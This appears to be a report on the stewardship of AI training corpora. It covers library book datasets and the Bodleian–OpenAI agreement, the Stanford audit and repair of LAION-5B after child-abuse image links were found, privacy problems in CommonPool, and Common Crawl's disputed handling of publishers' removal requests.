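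Two of these three models were built to imitate the past, which suits Harvard's scanned collection, where 89% of the volumes with a usable date were published between 1820 and 1920. Cargnelutti and colleagues warn that the books contain racism, sexism and colonial attitudes, and a general-purpose model would also learn a good deal of obsolete science from them. The collection is also small by current standards. Its 242 billion tokens equal 0.6% to 1.6% of the 15 to 40 trillion that Held gives for recent open-weight models.

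Early users also found that common filtering software, which is designed for web pages, handles books poorly. It may discard text that is not in English, which would remove half of Harvard's collection, and it breaks up books when it deletes repeated passages. The library was well placed to fix this, and in August 2026 the initiative released a second edition that labels each paragraph with its language and marks passages that also appear elsewhere. It also separates indexes, title pages and similar matter from the main text, so developers can decide what to leave out. The initiative removed page numbers, running headers and repeated scans from the second edition, but they remain in the first.

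### National libraries

Many European national libraries have similar collections, but until recently nobody had a detailed picture of how they share these collections with AI developers. The Conference of European National Librarians (CENL) ran a general survey on AI in 2024, which received 26 responses. In July 2026 it asked each national library for one coordinated reply to a more specific survey (CENL, *Text Datasets and AI Models*, 2026). The questions cover how libraries create, publish and govern text datasets, and especially how these relate to commercial and noncommercial AI models.

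*Text Datasets and AI Models in European National Libraries* (Lu, Ridge and colleagues, 2026) reports early results from a survey that CENL wants to use in a white paper. The survey defines a dataset broadly, to include bulk downloads and controlled access as well as published files. The broad definition matters because a library with no official AI corpus may still supply text for training. CENL says many libraries will have noticed bots copying text from their websites, sometimes heavily enough to slow the sites down.

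Norway's national library is trying to offer recent text with its owners' permission. It had already trained models to measure how much copyrighted material helps. According to Brygfjeld (2025), the government then gave the library a mandate to negotiate with rights holders, and parallel talks began for newspapers and literature. The two sides first discussed principles, including the type and age of the works, who could use them and for what purpose, and how to license the resulting models. Formal negotiations on licences and payment started in early 2025, and the money then had to go through parliament's budget process.

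Paying for training text is slower than scraping it, but it gives authors and publishers a say that they don't have under Common Crawl's arrangements. It also makes the cost visible, because elected politicians have to approve it. Choosing a licence for the finished model may be the hardest part. If the state pays for newspaper text and then gives the model away, any company could use it to build a product, including one that competes with the newspapers.

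Books out of copyright need no such negotiations. In July 2026 the National Library of the Netherlands and the Europeana Foundation, which brings together digitised European heritage, published a plan for a shared European collection. The collection, still a proposal, would make the full text of millions of digitised books available for research and AI, according to Open Future's *A feasibility study for a European Books Data Commons* (2026). Libraries would not each have to build their own software, and developers would have one set of conditions to follow.

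### The Bodleian's agreement with OpenAI

Scanning is expensive, which gives libraries a reason to accept help from AI companies. WBHM's *Boston Public Library aims to increase access to a vast historic archive* reports that the library's staff feed every item through a scanner by hand, at 300 to 400 pages an hour. The Bodleian, Oxford University's main library, has about 14 million printed items. If each had 200 pages, scanning them all at Boston's pace would take about 8 million hours.

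OpenAI is paying for a pilot at the Bodleian as part of a five-year agreement with the University of Oxford. According to Bodleian Libraries' *Oxford and OpenAI launch collaboration to advance research and education*, the pilot will put out-of-copyright material online for readers worldwide, including 3,500 old dissertations. The university also receives research grants and access to OpenAI's models. The money comes from NextGenAI, a programme in which OpenAI committed $50 million in grants, computing and model access to 15 institutions. An equal split would give each about $3.3 million, but Oxford's share is not public.

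The Bodleian Libraries' *Bodleian Digitisation Research project* describes scanning work that began in February 2025. Staff have made about 125,000 images of dissertations and scanned 429,000 catalogue cards. They are testing whether AI can read the cards and create catalogue records, and specialist librarians are checking the results. Librarians from all 23 Bodleian sites are helping to decide which items are suitable for scanning, so the library seems to have kept control of that choice.

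The public would clearly benefit if these scans became freely available, because readers would no longer have to visit Oxford to see the works. It is less clear what OpenAI receives, since neither the announcement nor the project description mentions whether the company may train on the scans or gets them before anyone else. Bodleian Libraries' *Digital Bodleian Terms of Use* encourage private study, teaching and noncommercial research. If OpenAI had separate permission for commercial use, a small competitor would be at a disadvantage in using text that nobody owns.

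Some older agreements gave a company much more. In 2015 the Bodleian granted limited exclusive rights over a digital version of its Nichols collection of early newspapers, for an initial period of ten years. The library lists this arrangement publicly, so outsiders can at least find out when the initial term ends. A similar notice for the OpenAI project, stating what the company may do with the files, would settle most of the uncertainty and take little effort.

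When OpenAI first approached Boston Public Library, the library told the company that anything it digitised would be for everyone, according to the Associated Press. In September 2026 the library and Harvard's initiative released a newspaper collection on those terms, so OpenAI, its competitors and local historians can all use it. *Historical newspapers dataset released* (English, 2026) describes 1.47 million scans from 1795 to 1930, with more than 16 billion tokens of text, all openly available.

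Horst Eidenmueller, an Oxford law professor, thinks universities settle for too little from AI companies. In *Wrong Way Round*, on the Oxford Faculty of Law blogs, he argues that a famous university lends an AI company its reputation, which helps the company win other customers. He estimates that Oxford's staff and students gain $4 million to $8 million a year from ChatGPT, while OpenAI might earn tens of millions over several years from institutions that follow Oxford's lead. The contracts are confidential, and his estimates are rough and concern the university's use of a chatbot rather than its books. But the argument about reputation also applies to a 400-year-old library, and a grant for scanners may be worth less than the reputation the library lends.

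Librarians disagree about how much control they should try to keep. In *Tech Company GLAM collection training requests*, part of a March 2026 discussion among librarians, Padilla favoured an essay by Dave Hansen of Authors Alliance that called such control a "false promise". Padilla would still make exceptions for Indigenous data and oral histories, where a library has responsibilities to a particular community. The Bodleian has begun work on its own policy for AI use of open collections, according to *AI And Open Collections*.

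The British government is also testing a commercial option, the Creative Content Exchange, where institutions could sell or license digitised cultural works. This could suit recent photographs or recordings, if the institution owns the rights or the owners agree. Charging for the text of old books would be harder, because developers can already get nearly a million of them from Harvard and, if Leppert's plan succeeds, will eventually be able to use them commercially for free.

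## Illegal and harmful content in public corpora

Librarians choose and handle the books they scan, but nobody looks at most of the material in a corpus scraped from the web. The best-known failure is LAION-5B, a list of 5.85 billion image links. Developers had already trained Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, on parts of the list when Stanford researchers found that some of its links led to child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

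Before publishing the list, LAION tried to screen out child sexual abuse images by searching for warning keywords and using a classifier to score how likely each picture was to be unsafe. Its leaders had discussed the risk in public chats as early as 2021, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*. David Thiel, who carried out the research at the Stanford Internet Observatory, told Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, that with help from a child-safety organisation LAION could have removed every known abuse image while assembling the list.

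### How Stanford searched LAION-5B

The search began in September 2023, after someone outside Stanford reported suspicious entries and said nobody had acted on them. Most American institutions are not allowed to view suspected CSAM, even to confirm what it is, according to an article reposted by the AI Incident Database. Thiel's team therefore had to find the images without looking at them.

The team relied mainly on hash matching, which compares short fingerprints of files with those of known files. It sent image links to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that fetches each picture and computes a perceptual hash. This hash is based on how the picture looks, so small changes such as resizing do not usually prevent a match. By default, PhotoDNA accepted about five links a second. Checking all 5.85 billion links would have taken 37 years, so the team began with the pictures LAION's own classifier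 had scored as most likely unsafe.

When PhotoDNA reported a match, the team sent the link to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P), whose staff are allowed to view such material and could confirm real cases and reject errors. The team then took each confirmed picture's embedding, a list of numbers that represents what the picture shows, and searched LAION-5B for the entries with the most similar embeddings. These "nearest neighbours" gave the team hundreds of thousands of new links to check with PhotoDNA. C3P's confirmation was important because a search based on a misidentified harmless picture would have returned more harmless pictures.

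PhotoDNA recognises only known images, so the team also ran a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety non-profit, to find possible new ones. C3P reviewed the highest-scoring images. Finally, the team compared the exact fingerprints in LAION-5B's metadata with a list from the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC).

*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023), published on 20 December, reported 3,226 suspected items of child sexual abuse material, of which outside bodies had confirmed 1,008. Some of the other 2,218 may also be abuse material, since reviewers cannot always tell how old someone in a picture is. About 30% of the links the team checked were already dead, so Thiel thought the true total was probably 30% to 50% higher. His "gut feeling", which is much less certain, was that it was two to five times higher.

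The pictures came from mainstream social networks as well as pornography sites. Many large platforms check pictures only when someone uploads them, so older pictures stay online if they were posted before the checks began or before anyone had listed them as abuse. Thiel was cautious about their effect on image generators, because a model that has learned about children and sexual activity can combine the two without having seen an abuse image. But he thought the abuse images probably had some influence, and that repeated copies could teach a model the likeness of particular victims.

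### The withdrawal and the repair

LAION withdrew its datasets on 19 December 2023, the day before Stanford published the report. LAION (2024) complains that it heard about the findings from a Bloomberg journalist rather than Stanford, which had known about some of the links for weeks or months. Computer security researchers usually warn the maintainer privately before they talk to the press. The complaint seems fair, because an earlier warning would have let LAION withdraw the links sooner.

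When LAION removed a few thousand links to abuse images from its dataset, it also removed tens of millions of other entries. Public datasets usually keep a history of changes, so deleting only the abuse links would have effectively published a list of them. LAION also had exact fingerprints of the dataset's images, computed in early 2023 for a study of data poisoning, so it could match them against lists from child-protection bodies without opening any links.

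| Supplier of the fingerprints | Fingerprints supplied | Matches in LAION-5B |
|---|---|---|
| C3P | 14 million | 1,129 |
| Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity | 2.2 million | 18 |
| Thiel, from Stanford's search | 3,114 | 1,714 |

The matches add up to 2,861, but LAION reports removing 2,236 links, presumably because some pictures appeared on more than one list. LAION calls 2,236 a strict upper bound on the links to potential CSAM known to its partners, and says it refutes claims of "many thousands". The second conclusion is too strong, because C3P and the IWF together account for at most 1,147 of the links, so at least 1,089, nearly half, matched only Stanford's list. Some of those pictures may have been legal, since Stanford's list included suspected items, but the result also shows how much exact matching against the charities' lists could miss.

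LAION adds that many of the 2,236 links were probably dead by 2024. Dead links limit what people can download now, but they might have worked in 2022, when developers were collecting pictures to train the first versions of Stable Diffusion.

On 30 August 2024, after eight months of work, LAION released the repaired list as Re-LAION-5B, with about 5.5 billion entries. It comes in two versions:

- Re-LAION-5B research leaves out pictures with an unsafe score above 0.95 if their text also contains suspicious keywords. LAION chose this threshold because the known abuse images had scored at least 0.95. The rule removed about 65 million entries.
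- Re-LAION-5B research-safe leaves out most pornography and other explicit material by lowering the threshold to 0.45. It removed about 176 million entries.

Users of either version must state their affiliation and accept that the data may contain disturbing material. LAION strongly advises against using the list in commercial products, but the Apache 2.0 licence it chose permits commercial use.

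The repair also removed links to legal pictures that should not have been in the dataset. Human Rights Watch found photographs of 362 Australian and 358 Brazilian children, and some entries gave enough information to identify the child. It reported 399 links to LAION, which removed them all, although LAION says it could confirm private information in only some. Human Rights Watch had reviewed fewer than 5,850 entries, less than 0.0001% of the dataset. Its count can't be extrapolated to the whole dataset because it was looking for children from particular countries, but many more such photographs probably remain.

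### Why random samples and hash lists miss illegal images

An auditor who cannot check billions of entries might check a random sample, but a sample can easily miss rare items. Stanford found 3,226 suspected items among 5.85 billion entries, or about one in 1.8 million. A random sample of one million entries would contain none of them about 58% of the time, or 84% of the time if only the 1,008 confirmed items are illegal.

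The auditor would need to sample about 5.4 million entries to have a 95% chance of including at least one of the 3,226 entries. Even then, the sample would only prove that the corpus had a problem. Cleaning the corpus requires checking every entry, which a steward can do with modest resources only by using fingerprints.

Fingerprints, by contrast, miss new material, because a picture goes on a hash list only after someone has found it and an analyst has judged it illegal. The UK Government acknowledges the same limit in border searches that use a police database, in its factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). Image generators make the delay more serious. The factsheet reports that the IWF identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, an increase of 26,385%, which implies only 13 the year before.

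An exact fingerprint also fails if someone changes a single pixel. Perceptual hashes tolerate small changes, and classifiers can flag pictures that nobody has listed, but both make mistakes that a person has to correct. Cretu (2025) found that current detection methods cannot remove all children from a dataset, so a dataset maker could not fully avoid these judgements by trying to leave out every picture of a child.

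### Who may search for illegal images

Searching for CSAM can itself be a crime, which makes it legally risky for a steward to check its own corpus. Thiel says ordinary researchers in the United States may not search for it, and believes they must report any they come across. In Britain, the IWF is one of the few organisations licensed to search for it online, according to CARE's *Government to allow testing of AI systems to prevent child sexual abuse* (2025). Stewards therefore depend on a few specialist bodies for the lists and for confirmation.

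In November 2025 the Home Office explained in the UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* that companies risked prosecution if they tested whether their models could produce abuse images. The resulting Act lets the Secretary of State authorise testers, under regulations that Parliament must approve. The memorandum describes testing whether a technology can create illegal material or was built to do so. It doesn't mention searching a training corpus, so the new defence may not cover British dataset makers who do this. The gap is strange because removing the images before training would be better than testing for their effects afterwards.

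### Personal data in CommonPool

DataComp CommonPool, released in April 2023 as a successor to LAION-5B, lists 12.8 billion image links with captions, also from Common Crawl. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) audited a random 0.1% of it, or 12.8 million entries. They used software to read text in the images and flag possible personal information, then checked the flagged items by hand because the software often flagged random strings of digits as identity numbers.

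In a sample of CommonPool, Hong and colleagues found credit cards, passports, driving licences and birth certificates, including documents belonging to children. They estimate that the full dataset contains at least 136,000 images of the CVs of people with a public online presence, or about one in every 94,000 entries. Sampling worked well because the aim was to estimate a total and because CVs are roughly 20 times as common in CommonPool as suspected CSAM was in LAION-5B. They could not have used the sample to remove the 99.9% of CVs outside it.

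CommonPool's makers ran a face detector when they built the dataset, and their download program blurs the detected faces by default. Hong and colleagues estimate that the detector missed at least 100 million real faces. It had marked 119 of the 139 pictures in one set that showed faces and gave full names with details such as religion or sexual orientation. Users can also switch off the blurring, and anyone can use the recorded face positions to extract the faces.

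### Searching FineWeb for harmful text

Harmful text is much more common than illegal images. An earlier study of 1% of a Common Crawl release found hate speech on 2% to 6% of pages and sexually explicit content on about 2%. A steward can estimate rates like these from a modest sample, but can't use it to identify every page that contains the material.

In *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb*, Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025) describe a way to search an entire corpus. They applied it to the German, French, Italian and Swiss German text, about 1.5 terabytes in total, in a filtered version of FineWeb-2 that the SwissAI project had prepared for its language model. Their software builds an inverted index, which records each word's position in every document where it appears, so searching for a phrase does not require reading the text again. Most searches took milliseconds,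 and all took less than two seconds.

Indexing the 634 gigabytes of German text took only about eight hours, and no process needed more than 5.2 gigabytes of memory. The software can find exact phrases, misspellings and combinations of terms. It also shows the surrounding text, which a person must read to tell a racist page from a history of racism. The search finds only the terms that someone thought to enter, and it doesn't remove harmful text. But a steward that published such an index would let outsiders check claims about the whole corpus, which few of them have the resources to do today.

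### Who is responsible?

An illegal picture on a website can reach a model through several organisations. In LAION's case, Common Crawl recorded the page, LAION listed the picture's address, Hugging Face and others distributed lists that included the address, and model developers downloaded the picture. The laws that apply to each organisation depend on its role and country.

| Role | EU | UK | US |
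|---|---|---|---|
| Crawler or dataset maker | GDPR for personal data; national laws against CSAM | UK GDPR; offences of making, sharing or possessing CSAM | Federal crime to possess or distribute CSAM knowingly; state privacy laws, with wide exceptions for public information |
| Site that hosts users' datasets or models | Digital Services Act: not liable for users' files until it knows they are illegal, and must then act quickly | Online Safety Act: must assess risks and remove illegal content; some sites must scan for known images | Must report apparent CSAM to NCMEC once it knows of it; no general duty to search |
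| Model developer | GDPR; national laws against CSAM; AI Act training-data summary | As for dataset makers, plus a new offence of making a model for creating CSAM | As for dataset makers |

LAION says it offers only links and is not responsible for what they lead to. When someone found their medical records through LAION-5B, a member of LAION replied that the website hosting the pictures was responsible. This defence is reasonable against a charge of possessing an image but weaker under the GDPR, because a link with a caption that names a patient is personal data. After talking to Hamburg's data protection commissioner in December 2023, LAION stated that the GDPR required the CSAM data to be deleted immediately.

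Developers face greater risk under criminal law because they download the pictures. Thiel told 404 Media that anyone who had downloaded all of LAION-5B without extraordinary precautions "absolutely" had CSAM. These laws were written for people who seek out such material, and he thinks nobody is sure how they apply to a thousand unseen images among billions. American law requires knowledge, and British law gives a defence to people who had not seen the picture and had no reason to suspect what it showed. Both protections look much weaker for a developer that read Stanford's report and kept its old download.

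Hong and colleagues explain that the GDPR protects personal data even when anyone can find it online, whereas the privacy laws of California and Oregon exempt much of what people have made public. California's law applies only to businesses above certain thresholds, so it would probably not cover a university or charity that compiled a dataset. Oregon's law has covered many non-profits since July 2025.

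Hosting sites can usually wait until someone reports a problem, but the UK is asking more of them. *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online* (2026), from the British regulator Ofcom, announces final rules that extend hash matching to more sites. Large platforms would also have to look for abuse images that are not yet on any list, but only in publicly shared content, according to Martin (2026), in *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*. The rules would take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves them. If they work, future crawls will contain fewer links to abuse images.

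Britain has also created an offence aimed at models. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it a crime to make, adapt, possess or supply a tool designed for creating abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. A hosting site is not guilty if it did not know what a user had uploaded and removed the tool promptly once it found out. The offence did not take effect when the Act became law, and the government says the offence will not criminalise AI developers. It therefore does not cover a general image generator whose training data happened to include illegal pictures, which was Thiel's main concern. Fortune (2023) reports that he wanted legitimate platforms to stop offering the older version of Stable Diffusion.

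The dataset maker seems best placed to prevent this kind of harm. LAION examined every picture once to check that it matched its caption, and could have compared the fingerprints then. Common Crawl had less to check because it mainly stores web pages, not the pictures on them. Hong and colleagues similarly argue for starting with the dataset, since one dataset can be used to train thousands of models. Developers still need to check the pictures when they download them, because a website can replace the picture at an address after the dataset maker has approved it.

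### The EU's training-data summary

Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023) reports that developers often lack clear records of their training data or do not share them, and describes the LAION case as an extreme example of this problem. Article 53 of the EU AI Act now requires providers of general-purpose AI models in the EU, including free, open-source models, to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used to train them. The duty began on 2 August 2025 for new models, while providers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply.

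The European Commission's template, published in July 2025, requires developers to name the large public datasets they used and to describe their licensed, scraped, user-supplied and synthetic data. For scraped data, they must list the top 10% of domains by the amount of content taken, with a lower requirement for small companies. They must also describe, in general terms, how they avoided or removed illegal content. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies that do not comply.

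A summary of this kind would have shown the public which models used LAION-5B, and therefore which developers needed to check their copies. It would not have revealed the illegal links, because it lists datasets and domains, not individual files. A developer can state that it used hash matching without publishing the number of matches or letting anyone repeat the test. The duty applies to model providers, so a steward that only publishes a corpus does not have to write a summary.

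### Are open corpora blamed because people can inspect them?

Thiel disagreed in advance with people who would use his report against open-source AI. His team could examine LAION-5B only because LAION had published it, and he suspects that companies with secret training data have the same problem to varying degrees. Human Rights Watch likewise says it could find the children's photographs only because the dataset was open. Stanford scanned no other dataset for its report, as Fortune points out, so the lack of similar findings elsewhere is not evidence that other corpora are cleaner. Punishing the one steward that allowed inspection would encourage the others to keep their data secret.

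Publishing a dataset can spread the harm. Every user of LAION-5B who wanted the pictures had to download them again, whereas a company that trains on an illegal picture in private keeps its copies to itself. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* observes that no central authority can then remove the material. Old copies remain even after the dataset is repaired. Users had downloaded CommonPool and its smaller versions 2.2 million times by the 2025 audit. Open tools can also cause harm. LAION's search page helped people find pictures of themselves, but according to Hong and colleagues it could equally help someone gather information about another person.

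The case for inspection is stronger than the case for unrestricted downloads, and a steward can allow inspection without allowing unrestricted downloads. Hash matching requires only image fingerprints, so a company with a private corpus could check it against the lists from C3P and the IWF, have an auditor repeat the check, and publish the number of matches. A public steward could do the same before its first release. The AI Act's summary requirement does not oblige either of them to do this.

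## Removal requests and the copies they do not reach

LAION took eight months to replace its image list after Stanford's report. Some news publishers have waited more than two and a half years for Common Crawl to delete their articles, and the two sides disagree about what it has done in that time. Part of the trouble is the word "removed", which people use for four different actions:

- Blocking keeps the crawler from collecting a page in future.
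- Hiding takes a page's entry out of the index, so a search no longer finds it, but leaves the page in the archive.
- Deleting erases the page from the steward's own files.
- Deleting copies erases the page from files that other people hold, including derived datasets.

Blocking or hiding data takes little effort. Deleting it takes more, and a steward can rarely delete other people's copies because it doesn't control the computers that hold them.

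### From notice to deletion

A publisher's request usually lists domains rather than individual articles. *Unauthorized Use of Content for AI Purposes* (2026), a letter to Common Crawl from the News Media Alliance, an American trade association, has a list of hundreds of domains attached, from CNN's to those of small-town papers in Kansas. A steward can easily match domains against its index, but it will miss copies of articles that other sites have republished. Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues (2026), in *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in*, think a rights holder cannot opt out every copy of a work. They work for Sony AI, whose parent company owns a great deal of music and film.

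The publisher can block the crawler itself by adding the two lines given in Common Crawl's *CCBot* to its robots.txt file. The lines take effect only when the crawler next reads the file. Common Crawl says it checks for changes "periodically", and the News Media Alliance has asked it what that means.

Removing pages already in the archive takes more work. The steward has to search the index of every past crawl, and Common Crawl has more than 100 of them. Each match gives the location of one stored page. The steward then has to erase the page from the WARC file, its metadata from the WAT file and its extracted text from the WET file. If the steward erased only the WARC record, the text would remain in the WET file, which is the most convenient version for training a language model.

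Finally, someone has to tell the people who hold copies about the removal request. Common Crawl lets anyone download its archive without registering, so it can only publish a notice, which those people may not read.

### Is deletion impossible?

Common Crawl says it cannot edit a WARC file after publication without breaking the file's integrity. The files' structure suggests that deletion is laborious but possible.

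As Thompson explains, a WARC file is a sequence of separately compressed blocks, one for each page, and the index gives the position of each block. For example, the June 2021 crawl's copy of the XML specification is a block of 55,091 bytes.

Common Crawl could make a new copy of the file without the 55,091 bytes. Every later page in the file would then start 55,091 bytes earlier, so the index would need new positions for all of them. Replacing the block with filler of the same length would be simpler, because the other positions would not change. Either way, Common Crawl would have to upload a new version of the whole file, because Amazon's storage service does not let users change a few bytes inside a stored file.

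Removal is expensive because a publisher's articles are scattered across many files. *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.14 billion pages in 100,000 WARC files totalling 84.78 tebibytes, or about 21,400 pages per file on average. If a publisher has k articles spread at random over these files, the expected number of files that contain at least one is 100,000 × (1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^k).

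| Articles to delete from one crawl | Files to replace | Data to rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 100 | 0.08 tebibytes |
| 10,000 | about 9,500 | 8.1 tebibytes |
| 160,000 | about 79,800 | 67.7 tebibytes |

At 44 kilobytes a page, 10,000 articles take up less than half a gigabyte, so Common Crawl would rewrite about 20,000 times as much data as it erased. The last row roughly represents a very large publisher. The New York Times counts at least 16 million records of its content in the archive, or 160,000 per crawl if they were spread evenly over 100 crawls. Deleting them would require replacing about four-fifths of the files.

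A steward that has to replace most of its files for one publisher can handle all the other publishers' requests at the same time. The archive is a little over nine petabytes. A hundred machines, each moving 1.25 gigabytes a second, could read it and write it back in about 40 hours. The job would take longer than that because engineers would also have to test the software, rebuild the indexes and repeat the process as new requests arrived. The work is a serious expense for a charity that spent $1.3 million in 2024, though it could reduce the cost by grouping requests into one deletion a year.

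A better argument for leaving the files alone is that deletion makes research harder to reproduce. But Common Crawl could issue a new edition under a new name, as LAION did, and publish a list of the files it changed. The News Media Alliance also points out that Common Crawl's terms of use let it remove any crawled content at any time, for any reason.

### The dispute between Common Crawl and publishers

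The New York Times asked Common Crawl to remove its articles in July 2023. That November, a Times spokesman said the newspaper was pleased that Common Crawl had complied, according to PPC Land.

The Danish Rights Alliance, which acts for publishers and other rights holders in Denmark, made a similar request in July 2024. On 2 September it announced in *Common Crawl web archive stops illegal copying of Danish media houses' content* (2024) that Common Crawl had stopped collecting pages from the Danish sites and would review its existing datasets to remove their content. In December 2024 Common Crawl's lawyer wrote that this work had begun and that about 50% of the content was gone from the "data archive". Other publishers who kept asking heard that removal was 50%, then 70%, then 80% complete.

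On 17 September 2025, Common Crawl (2025) published its opt-out registry, explaining that many users of its data did not know about the legal requests it had received. The registry does not change the archive, but it gives developers a list of domains to exclude.

PPC Land reports that Alex Reisner's investigation, published in The Atlantic on 4 November 2025, found large quantities of articles from the Times, the Danish publishers and others still in the archive. The storage system records when each file was last modified, and no content file appeared to have changed since 2016. Common Crawl has added new files every month since then, so this must mean that it had not altered files after publishing them. This is strong evidence against deletion, because replacing a file would have given it a new date.

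Reisner also tested the search page on Common Crawl's website. A search for the Times's domain returned "no captures" for every crawl from 2013 to 2022, although most of those crawls contained Times articles. Searches for more than 1,000 other domains, most of them belonging to publishers, gave similarly false results for several crawls. At least one publisher had used the search page to check on its removal request and concluded that its articles were gone.

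Common Crawl replied the same day that it had always been open about how complex and unfinished the work was. It said that when a publisher asks for removal, it filters the publisher's addresses out of later crawls and makes them inaccessible through its public tools and indexes. The stored files stay as they are. It also said that a "no captures" result on the search page reflects how it generates the index and does not confirm that a page is gone.

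The reply accepts Reisner's main finding that the articles were still there. But it is hard to reconcile with the lawyer's email, which referred to the archive, not an index. The percentages may have been the share of indexes that Common Crawl had filtered, which would explain how they rose while no file changed. Skrenta, Common Crawl's executive director, did not tell Reisner where the percentages came from.

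Hiding pages from the index also does little to keep them out of AI training. A researcher who wants one article needs the index to find it, but a developer building a training corpus downloads and reads whole files. A filtered index most affects researchers and the publishers themselves, who lose the easiest way to check whether their articles are still in the files.

Also on 4 November 2025, the Dutch anti-piracy organisation BREIN announced the removal of more than two million news articles from Common Crawl. Piracy Monitor's *Netherlands* reports that Common Crawl "is removing" them, while Creative Industries News' *Common Crawl removes over two million news articles from its database* reports that it already has. Neither mentions the stored files. Common Crawl stated the same day that it does not edit those files, so it probably hid the articles from the index and blocked them from future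 crawls.

American publishers then complained jointly in a News Media Alliance letter of 29 April 2026. According to Bloomberg Law's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026), the letter covered 20 publishers, including CNN, NBC and USA Today. They asked Common Crawl to delete articles quickly on request, prohibit the use of its archive for AI and warn users not to use content from domains in the registry. They also complained that the registry is one of 27 links at the bottom of the home page and does not include an instruction not to use the listed content. News/Media Alliance's *News Publishers Demand Accountability from Common Crawl Over Unauthorized Use of Content* adds that a French press association had also asked for removal.

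In June another trade association, Digital Content Next, sent a cease-and-desist letter through its lawyer. It claimed that Common Crawl sometimes confirmed it was complying, then said much later that the cost of solving technical problems prevented it from doing so (Tobitt, 2026, *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*). The lawyers were considering whether such statements amounted to fraudulent or negligent misrepresentation. Skrenta declined to comment on the letter. By then the registry listed more than 900 news sites under the News Media Alliance's name, so Common Crawl had acted on at least that part of the April letter.

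| Request | What the parties reported | What "removed" most likely meant |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times, July 2023 | The Times said in 2023 that Common Crawl had complied, and later that it had deleted most of the content | Hidden from the search page; articles remained in the stored files |
| Danish publishers, July 2024 | No new copying from September 2024; about 50% removed by December | Blocked and probably hidden; articles remained in the stored files |
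| Dutch publishers, 2025 | More than two million articles removed, or being removed | Probably blocked and hidden |
| News Media Alliance, April 2026 | More than 900 sites in the registry by June | Listed as opted out; no report of deletion |
| Digital Content Next, June 2026 | Common Crawl confirmed compliance in some cases, then cited the cost | Not deleted, by the publishers' account |

Skrenta wrote in June 2026 that Common Crawl was still refining the registry. On 24 November, Common Crawl's blog listed no post announcing that it had deleted publishers' pages from stored files, but it listed several about making the archive easier to get. Common Crawl has put the April 2026 crawl on Hugging Face as well as Amazon, and web browsers can now fetch its data directly. Fully removing an article would require deleting it from each place that hosts the archive.

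### The EU's opt-out from data mining

Publishers in the EU have a legal right to object in advance. Article 4 of the 2019 Copyright Directive lets anyone copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining, unless the rights holder has expressly reserved this use. For works online, the reservation should be machine-readable. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models in the EU to have a policy for finding and respecting these reservations. Article 3 of the directive contains a separate exception for scientific research, which has no opt-out.

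The directive allows people who mine data under Article 4 to keep their copies for as long as the mining requires. It does not specify whether they must delete a copy made in 2022 if the publisher adds a reservation in 2026. A developer who makes a fresh copy for a new training run in 2026 is arguably bound by the new reservation, even if the text comes from an old crawl. On this reading, the law would do more to keep old articles out of new models than to remove them from archives.

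A German photographer, Robert Kneschke, brought the best-known case on these rules. He found his pictures in LAION's list and asked for their removal. LAION's lawyers replied that it held no pictures to delete and demanded that he pay their fees. He then sued over a copy LAION had made while building the list in 2021, when it downloaded one of his photographs from an agency's website to check that the picture matched its caption. The agency's terms of use, written in ordinary English, prohibited automated downloading.

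The Hamburg Regional Court ruled for LAION on 27 September 2024. It held that the research exception covered the download, because building a dataset can be a step towards later research and LAION published the result for free. It therefore did not have to decide whether the agency's terms were a valid reservation, but it suggested that they might be, since modern software can interpret ordinary language.

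Kneschke appealed, and the Hanseatic Higher Regional Court dismissed the appeal on 10 December 2025. It held that LAION could rely on both the general mining exception and the research exception. The court was stricter than the lower court about the reservation in the agency's terms. It held that software must have been able to read and act on a reservation at the time of the copying, and that Kneschke had not shown that software could do this with ordinary prose in 2021. The court allowed a further appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court.

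The appeal ruling helps anyone who copied pages in 2021 more than anyone who copies them now. Today's language models can easily parse a sentence that forbids scraping, so the same terms might count as machine-readable in a case about a recent crawl. Publishers would be safer with a standard signal. Hutiri and colleagues compare ten systems for expressing such preferences. Some can permit a page's use in search while refusing its use in training, a distinction that robots.txt has no explicit way to express.

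Both rulings concern the copy LAION made to check a caption. They do not settle whether a company may train a commercial model on the photograph, and they give a rights holder no way to retrieve copies that other people made from the list.

### Withdrawn datasets that stayed in use

People may go on using a dataset for years even after its steward withdraws all of it. In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (2021), Peng, Mathur and Narayanan examined nearly 1,000 papers that cited three image datasets of people. Two had been withdrawn in 2019 after criticism over privacy and surveillance. Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M contained about 10 million photographs of some 100,000 people, many of whom did not know they were in it. DukeMTMC contained video of students and others walking across Duke University's campus.

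Researchers continued to publish work based on both datasets. Some used copies of the originals, and others used derived datasets, which contained cleaned or relabelled pictures and had their own names and download pages. Withdrawing the originals did not affect those pages, and a researcher might not realise where the pictures came from. Models trained on the data also remained available. Peng and colleagues found that poor communication made the problem worse, since people could not tell from a broken download link that they should stop using the data.

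They recommend that stewards explain clearly why they have withdrawn a dataset, and that conferences and journals help discourage its use. Their method probably underestimates the problem because it counts only uses that led to a published paper. It would miss a company that trained a face recognition product on MS-Celeb-1M without publishing.

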